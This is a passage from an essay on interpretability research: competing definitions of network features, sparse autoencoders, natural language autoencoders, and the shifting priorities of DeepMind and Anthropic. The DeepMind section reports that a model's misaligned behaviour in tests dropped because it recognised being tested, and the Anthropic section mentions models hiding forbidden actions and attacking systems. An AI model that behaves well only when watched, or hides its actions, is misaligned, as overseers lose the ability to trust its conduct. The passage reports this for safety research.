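A more detailed study then found that the layer approximates an integral instead. The squares and the integral would be different intermediate variables, even though both explanations describe how the same layer does the same multiplication.

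A toy example shows how several lists of features can fit one network. Suppose a model has to recognise blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes, and an analyst studies it on twenty pictures. One layer represents colour as −1 for blue and 1 for red, and shape as −1 for an egg and 1 for a cube. The next layer uses these two numbers to choose a word. The analyst could describe the first layer in three ways:

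| Features | Number in the list | Active on one picture |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 2 |
| One for each kind of object | 4 | 1 |
| One for each picture | 20 | 1 |

All three lists can account for the model's answers on the twenty pictures. Listing the two properties is like recovering the variables of a computer program. Listing the four objects is like sorting a program's possible inputs into classes that should behave alike, then testing each class. The list of twenty only records what happens on each picture.

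A sparse autoencoder might move down this table as its dictionary grows. Other information in the layer can also lead it to learn a latent for each of the four objects. Suppose the blue eggs are furry and the layer encodes this in a third number, which is 1 for blue eggs and 0 for the other objects, so a blue egg is at (−1, −1, 1). Latents for colour and shape can reconstruct only the first two numbers, while a latent for blue eggs can reconstruct all three. The dictionary of four objects then reconstructs the layer better, even if the model's answers depend almost entirely on colour and shape.

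The lists differ in what they predict for new inputs. If the model represents shape separately, it may still treat a purple egg as an egg, but the list of four objects gives no prediction for purple eggs. That list can still be useful. If the model behaves the same way on all blue eggs, someone looking for faults can test four cases instead of every possible picture. In other tasks, the network may have learned the individual cases themselves, as with celebrities' dates of birth, which probably follow no rule.

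"Feature" can therefore mean anything from a memorised case to a basic variable of the computation. Two researchers may disagree about how many features a layer has simply because they are counting different things.

### An elephant and its attributes

The egg example leaves open whether the network has one correct list that the analyst could find with more evidence. Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop parameter decomposition, described a case in which a network would have two correct lists. He imagined a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, one for each of 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal's direction is a mixture of these attributes.

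Some circuits in this model read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, perhaps to infer that a furry animal in the room could be a problem for someone with allergies. The model may use the same direction for size in text about houses or economies.

An example with two attributes shows the difficulty. The axes are size and greyness, and the elephant direction is (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions an elephant, the activation vector is also (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads along the elephant direction gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and a circuit that reads size gets 0.8. Both readings are correct, and the model uses both. But the elephant direction alone accounts for the whole vector, as do size and greyness together, so adding all three contributions gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the real activation.

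A dictionary could include all three directions and halve their values, but the values would no longer match what the circuits read. If it includes only animals, a circuit that reads size will seem to have many small links to different animals. If it includes only attributes, the circuit for facts about elephants will have up to 50 links. These problems arise even though every feature in the example is a single number that a circuit can read along a direction. The claim that the activation vector is the sum of all the features is a further assumption, which Bushnaq thought many researchers were making without noticing.

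Bushnaq argued that a bundle of attributes such as "elephant" deserves its own place in the description when circuits read that particular combination. He was answering a possible objection that "elephant" is just a bundle of attributes in this example, and that the model may have no concept of an elephant because it couldn't distinguish a small, pink, furry one from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. He also noted that the basic problem should remain even if 50 random dimensions were added to give each animal something of its own.

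This standard can increase the number of units. If further training taught the model how many points animals' names are worth in Scrabble, a new circuit might read a mixture that includes a high Scrabble score, while the older circuit for facts about elephants would still read the original mixture. Bushnaq accepted that the model would have two related but distinct features, and thought a good method should show both.

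The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq only guessed that such cases are common. But it shows that a network could have real, readable variables that no single dictionary describes correctly. Methods that study what the weights read might find both sets of variables, which was one reason for decomposing weights instead of activations.

### Natural kinds and useful posits

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its members share something that explains why they behave alike. Gold is the usual example, because all gold atoms have 79 protons. Weeds are not a natural kind, since what they share is that gardeners don't want them. Jade is in between, because the word turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, each of which is a natural kind.

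Smith's and Bushnaq's arguments suggest that "feature" is more like "jade", which covers two distinct minerals, than like "weed", which covers any unwanted plant. Animals and attributes are both real variables in Bushnaq's model, and Smith accepts that many directions represent something. Both doubt that everything a network has learned or computes belongs to a single category.

Features could also be useful posits, things we assume exist because the assumption helps us predict a system. We can predict a calculator's answers by supposing that it represents numbers and follows the rules of arithmetic, without knowing how its circuits work. Dennett defended this way of predicting behaviour. Treating features as posits explains why a label can be useful when nobody has found a matching part, but it wouldn't help an engineer identify which part to change.

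The main evidence that features are more than a convenience for researchers is that similar ones recur in separately trained networks, as Bricken and colleagues found for latents and others found for curve detectors. This evidence is strong for particular features, especially where the architectures differ, but weaker for the category as a whole, because networks trained on similar data may share regularities of that data. And even if every vision model detects curves, this doesn't show that curve detectors, calendar circles and facts about elephants are all the same kind of thing.

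Olah answers complaints about the definition of "feature" by drawing on the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, who held that good definitions emerge from research and should change with it. Lakatos's main example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One can conclude either that the formula is false or that the hollow cube isn't the right sort of solid. Mathematicians improved their definitions by arguing over such cases.

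This is a good reason not to demand a final definition before starting work. But changing a definition can also protect a claim from every counterexample, so each change needs to lead to something new. Olah's 2024 decision to allow multidimensional features does fairly well on this test. Researchers later found attention heads that rotate a whole curve of character counts, an operation that is hard to see in a list of separate directions.

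Putting circuits first, as Smith suggested, doesn't remove the problem of definition. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes having thought of circuits as units that training selects, a little like organisms under natural selection. On that view, how to tell one circuit from the next seemed a detail to fill in later. The essay treats it as the central problem and calls for a clearer account of what kinds of things make up a network's computation.

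### DeepMind's change of priorities

If the right unit depends on the purpose, as Williams and colleagues argue, researchers can choose a practical problem first and then use whatever units help with it. DeepMind's interpretability team adopted roughly this approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Smith and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks.

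The team now starts with a task that has a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than those from sparse autoencoders.

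Nanda and colleagues also judged their own work on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately a dictionary rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents, but didn't know what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Latents were also poor at removing knowledge from a model, but were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person or thing.

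These results are evidence that latents are not the best tool for every task. They are weaker evidence about what networks are made of, since a correct list of a network's parts could still be a poor basis for a classifier. The steering example relies on the weak claim, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by subtracting a direction.

The team gave some reasons that bear on fundamental units. It saw no sign that the approximation error of dictionaries would go away, and it thought interventions were hard to interpret because networks tend to compensate for removed parts. Even so, it called complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and said it couldn't rule out success with more time. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, more bluntly described the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

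### Describing activations without a fixed list

Anthropic developed a method that doesn't need a list of units at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model to work together. The first receives an activation vector in place of a token's usual starting vector and writes a short description of it. The second, which has only the layers up to the one the vector came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces

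$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The second model learns directly from the error. The first learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that let the second rebuild the vector more accurately.

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model always returns the average vector and 1 if it is always exactly right. For example, if the vectors' average squared distance from their mean is 1 and the average squared error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

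Sentences can combine words in any number of ways, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size or decide whether "blue square" gets its own entry, as they would with a sparse autoencoder. The descriptions also led to useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as probably a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

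Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether descriptions match something the model uses. Claude was writing a couplet whose second line usually ended in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the change worked only about half the time.

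A highly accurate autoencoder can still produce false descriptions, because training doesn't require the text to mean the same thing to the second model as it does to a person. Before the main training, researchers train the first model on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each vector, which helps to keep its descriptions readable. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much these summaries matter, using Qwen2.5-7B. When the summaries were entirely implausible, the autoencoder still became nearly as accurate, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. Autoencoders trained in the usual way also add unsupported details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The Anthropic researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check important findings by other methods.

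The method avoids choosing units, but it doesn't show that there are none. Its descriptions are not parts of the network, and they don't identify which weights produced a state or which later steps use it. The method would probably also work badly for something like Smith's loop counter, which has a role in the computation but no obvious description in terms of the text.

### Anthropic's priorities at the end of 2026

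On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a shift similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

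The reasons for using methods that work now were mostly about urgency, and they are good reasons whether or not networks have fundamental units. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Researchers also need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

Both laboratories have therefore postponed the question. DeepMind's team is openly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, but its evidence mainly concerns the methods researchers have tried so far. Some work on the question continues with the laboratories' support. For example, Shone and Dunlap's case for returning to neurons came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and appeared ten days before Lindsey's announcement.
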